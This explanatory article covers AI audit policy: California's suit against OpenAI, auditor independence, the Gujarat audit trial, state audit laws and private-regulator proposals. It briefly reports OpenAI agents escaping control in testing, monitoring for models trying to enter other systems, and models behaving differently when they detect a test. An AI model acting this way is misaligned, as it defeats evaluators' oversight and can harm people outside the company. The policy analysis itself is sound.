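In August, a group of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in October and sued it on 16 November. He sued under laws much older and broader than AI disclosure laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. The state says that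 OpenAI misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's charge that the company "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The public knows the number because an official with legal powers asked questions, though Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling him.

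OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. It told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI has a fair point about being singled out, since a company that reports its own failures gives prosecutors more to work with than one that keeps quiet. But its response doesn't address the claim that its earlier statements about safety were misleading.

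No court has ruled on the case. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the OpenAI Foundation and the company would owe $200,000 each, which would hardly matter to either. The state has also asked the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and either could cost far more.

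In August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get into other people's systems (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that in 2025 the company had warned Governor Gavin Newsom about the cost of fragmented state rules, without naming SB 53. OpenAI had already introduced expensive monitoring of its own by August, so the amendment would make competitors bear a similar cost. The amendment could still be good, because a rival's runaway agent can do as much damage as OpenAI's.

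### Who hires the auditor

An independent auditor could address several of these gaps by reading the full version of a redacted document, rerunning a test and telling officials whether the company's account is true. But the auditor's independence depends on who controls it.

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $5 million a year and would normally keep it for five years. If a harsh report makes the developer 40 percentage points more likely to switch auditors immediately, writing one costs the auditor $10 million on average, even if the developer never makes a threat. The developer can also talk to several auditors beforehand and choose the one with the easiest tests. Because there are few frontier developers, an auditor with a reputation for being difficult could soon run out of customers.

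Auditors can depend on AI companies even when the companies don't pay them. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. METR needs the companies' permission to see their unreleased models, and a company can withdraw that permission as easily as it can end a contract.

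Financial auditing has had the same problem for much longer. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with accounts that its auditor had approved, Congress transferred the power to hire and dismiss auditors from the managers of listed companies to independent directors, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their own auditors. Anthropic has to follow these rules for its accounts now that its shares trade on the Nasdaq, but no similar rule applies to an audit of its safety tests.

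### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Changing who controls an auditor can make a large difference. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan showed this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a randomised trial in Gujarat, India. The state required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state's pollution board. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

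The researchers worked with the board for two years and 473 factories. About half carried on as before. For the other half, they made several changes at once:

- The board assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover careful work.
- Independent engineers returned to some factories, chosen at random, and measured the pollution again.
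- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. When the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, as one would expect if they were making them up.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the result doesn't depend on having found better auditors. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the board once it received accurate readings.

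The trial can't show which change mattered most. For example, random assignment may have achieved little without the engineers' second visits. Gujarat's board adopted random assignment in 2015.

### How far the result applies to AI

The auditors in Gujarat had a reason to please whoever could replace them, and that reason is not specific to pollution audits. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI developers should not choose and pay their own auditors, but much weaker evidence about how accurate AI audits would be if they stopped doing so.

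AI audits are harder to check than pollution audits. A second engineer can measure a factory's smoke the next day and compare it with the legal limit, but for most dangers from AI, no law sets a numerical limit. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and a regulator that saw the disagreement couldn't easily tell whether it came from bias or judgement. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test.

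Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and plenty of engineers who could measure their pollution. Only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and many of their staff used to work for a developer or may hope to. If a state had four qualified auditors and two had close ties to OpenAI, random assignment would give OpenAI one of those two half the time. Excluding them would help, but OpenAI might then only ever be audited by the other two.

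Checking an auditor's results may be easier for AI than for pollution, because a test that runs on a computer can be cheap to repeat. Suppose an auditor misreports the results of 10 out of 50 tests, and a second team reruns five tests chosen at random. The second team has about a 69% chance of rerunning at least one of the misreported tests. This only works if the developer keeps the same version of the model and the second team has access to it.

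Someone also has to act on honest reports. In a later experiment, Duflo and her colleagues had some Gujarat factories inspected much more often. The inspectors found more violations, but average pollution barely fell, because the state's pollution board reserved its penalties for extreme cases. AI audits could likewise do little for safety if officials ignore the findings.

### California's audit laws

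California legislators have tried to require AI audits. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year and show the Attorney General the full report on request, according to Legiplex. The July 2025 version of SB 53 also required yearly audits, but only from 2030 and only to check whether a company had followed its own protocols (California Assembly, 2025). The delay was meant to give an auditing industry time to grow. The final version of SB 53 dropped the audit requirement.

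In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, which are auditors that have shown they can assess an AI system's risks. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws to register. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said industry cannot be left to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

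Industry can still do so, because neither law requires developers to be audited. The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, states this explicitly. Another new California law, SB 1119, does require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

The rules for a developer that does want an audit are stricter than nothing but weaker than Gujarat's:

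| | Gujarat's trial | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The pollution board, at random | The company |
| Who pays | A central fund | The company, at market rates that can't depend on the result |
| Who can replace the auditor | The pollution board | The company; the state can withdraw a designation |
| Who repeats the checks | Independent engineers | Nobody in particular |

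Under AB 1405, auditors may not review their own earlier work, and former employees must wait 12 months before auditing a company in the area they worked in. Auditors must also keep their reports for ten years, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. The limits on who may audit exclude obvious conflicts of interest, but a company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can still hire a different one the next year. SB 813 bans tying an auditor's pay to its findings, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor can be paid in full for a harsh report and then lose the contract.

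The laws do little to inform the public, either. Each designated organisation must send the state a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, with redactions where necessary, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company. Developers will also have a say in what counts as a good audit, because the state must invite engineers from competing AI companies to its working groups, along with safety experts. That is reasonable in such a technical field, but the experts may find it hard to check what the engineers tell them.

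SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm that an AI model caused, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may count it in the company's favour, though the meaning is unclear. If they do, developers that expect a good report would want an audit, but those expecting a bad one might prefer to have nothing in writing. An early version of the bill might have given certified developers a legal presumption in their favour, according to Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Another version would have created a state AI commission, which a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly still described, but the law that Newsom signed includes neither provision.

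Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered officials to implement both laws faster. Officials now have until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to set up the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. No developer could therefore hire a designated organisation in 2026.

His order also asked a panel of experts to suggest stronger rules, and he published their recommendations on 18 November. They would make independent testing compulsory throughout a model's training, development and use, and the state would set the standards that every company has to meet, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters lists several others:

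- Developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- The state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself.
- Officials could order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

The recommendation to assign auditors is the closest to what was done in Gujarat. CalMatters mentions neither a central fund to pay the auditors nor second checks of their work, so an assigned auditor might still get its fee from the company it examines. This would matter less if the company could not refuse or dismiss the auditor. The recommendations have no legal force, but the next governor, Xavier Becerra, says he will work quickly to put full incident reporting and shutdown powers into law. Legislators could introduce bills from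 7 December.

Some of the people who design these rules have worked closely with AI companies. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor on Newsom's panel, has written about AI regulation with Jack Clark of Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, is one of 13 contributors to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. None of this is improper, and the state needs their knowledge, but these ties are a reason for California to publish who proposed each standard for auditors.

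### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies choose their own auditors. The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so an auditor who found a serious problem could not use it to force a change. According to Mondaq, the executives who signed it endorsed self-regulation over government oversight. Gizmodo reported that Trump has since named Jay Clayton to lead what he calls a Super Intelligence Force, but the appointment does not make the accord binding.

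A company's public promise can have some legal effect even if it was voluntary. If a developer advertised that independent auditors check its models but appointed none, the Federal Trade Commission might treat this as deceiving customers. Bonta's case against OpenAI relies partly on a similar argument. The risk of such a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible, and "independent auditors" could mean many things.

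Dario Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators goes further by placing outsiders inside developers' offices. In September he committed Anthropic to this, whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could watch a model during training and see how staff use it long before release. They might also learn about incidents that harm no one outside the company.

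But people who work in an office every day may come to share its outlook, even if someone else pays them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants but limits how long each may stay at one site. The inspectors are also public employees, and a plant can't remove them. If Anthropic could dismiss a resident evaluator or veto what they publish, the evaluator would see more than a visiting auditor but might be no freer to report it.

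California could make the pledge a legal duty. Newsom's order asked the panel to consider placing independent monitors inside the companies, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In their accounts of the recommendations, CalMatters and Random Lengths News mention compulsory testing but not permanent monitors inside the companies.

### A public regulator and its critics

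A government could create a public regulator to test models and punish companies, instead of improving private audits. Developers couldn't replace this regulator, and the public could at least vote out the politicians in charge of it.

Dean Ball, a fellow at several American think tanks, opposes a single national regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that one agency with broad powers over AI would give lobbyists a single target. Developers would influence it because they understand the technology better than its staff do. Ball is more worried about lobbying by groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies. A medical association might, for example, persuade the agency to require that a doctor check every answer a chatbot gives about health. This would make some patients safer but deprive others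 of the only advice they can afford.

Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a good agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips, has wide support in both parties but lacks the money to do its job and relies on outdated computer systems. He accepts that governments can recruit experts, since the British and American AI safety institutes did.

Under his alternative, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers, who could choose whether to take part. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. Competition between the certifiers would show which methods work.

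The protection from lawsuits is a serious drawback. If criminals used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not recover its losses from the developer. In the earlier example of a $60 million safety test, a developer that expected to pay for none of the damage would have no reason of its own to run the test, so the certifier would have to require it. Ball accepts that developers should bear a meaningful share of the costs they impose on others, and includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient. But a company that can choose a different certifier has little need to capture one. Lobbyists could also target the office that authorises the certifiers, which would be another chokepoint.

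### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) also proposes that private regulators compete, but would require developers to buy the services of a licensed one. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving this to industry bodies lets unelected people make choices about values. Under their proposal, the government would decide what result it wants, for instance that a hiring system does not discriminate. Private regulators would work out how to achieve it, and the government would license those that can show their methods work.

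Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the customers, but he and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed.

The proposal is most convincing where results are frequent enough to measure. A government could compare fraud rates at banks that use different regulators and take away the worst one's licence. Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of comparison. Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic accident under a good regulator and 2% under a bad one. The chance of no accident in ten years would be about 61% with the good regulator and 36% with the bad one, so a clean record would be weak evidence of which regulator a country had. The government would have to judge regulators by near misses and test results, and would need its own experts to interpret them.

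Private regulators may also put too little effort into their work. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, examine how a government could pay them to do better. In their model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good tools. Companies see this choice, then decide whether to develop AI safely. If the risks and the rewards of cutting corners are within a certain range, companies develop AI safely only when the regulator has invested in good tools.

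Bova and colleagues show why paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe system they catch can fail. Suppose good tools cost the regulator $1 million, the bounty is $3 million, and the government discovers every unsafe system the regulator misses. A careless regulator spends nothing on tools and catches no unsafe systems.

| Payment from the government | Careful regulator's profit | Careless regulator's profit |
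|---|---|---|
| Always $3 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| $3 million only for catching an unsafe system | A loss of $1 million | $0 |
| $3 million unless the regulator missed an unsafe system | $2 million | $0 |

When regulators earn a bounty for catching unsafe companies, a careful regulator deters companies from being unsafe, so it catches none and earns nothing. Regulators therefore do better by being careless, and companies then stop being careful too. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", which reward a regulator for the accidents its reputation prevents.

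The third scheme works only if the government discovers enough of the missed systems. In this example, a careless regulator that escaped detection would collect $3 million, so the government has to discover more than a third of the missed systems before being careful pays better. If the payment were $1.25 million, the government would have to discover more than 80%. A higher payment reduces the share the government has to discover, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments can lead to too much regulation when the risks are low.

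Their results come from simulated markets with 50 regulators and 50 companies. Real markets would have far fewer of both, and developers might not know how good a regulator's tools are until the regulator had tested them. Even in a small market, the government would still need to find dangers that regulators missed. It could use random second checks like those in Gujarat, but the checkers could not work for the regulator they were checking.
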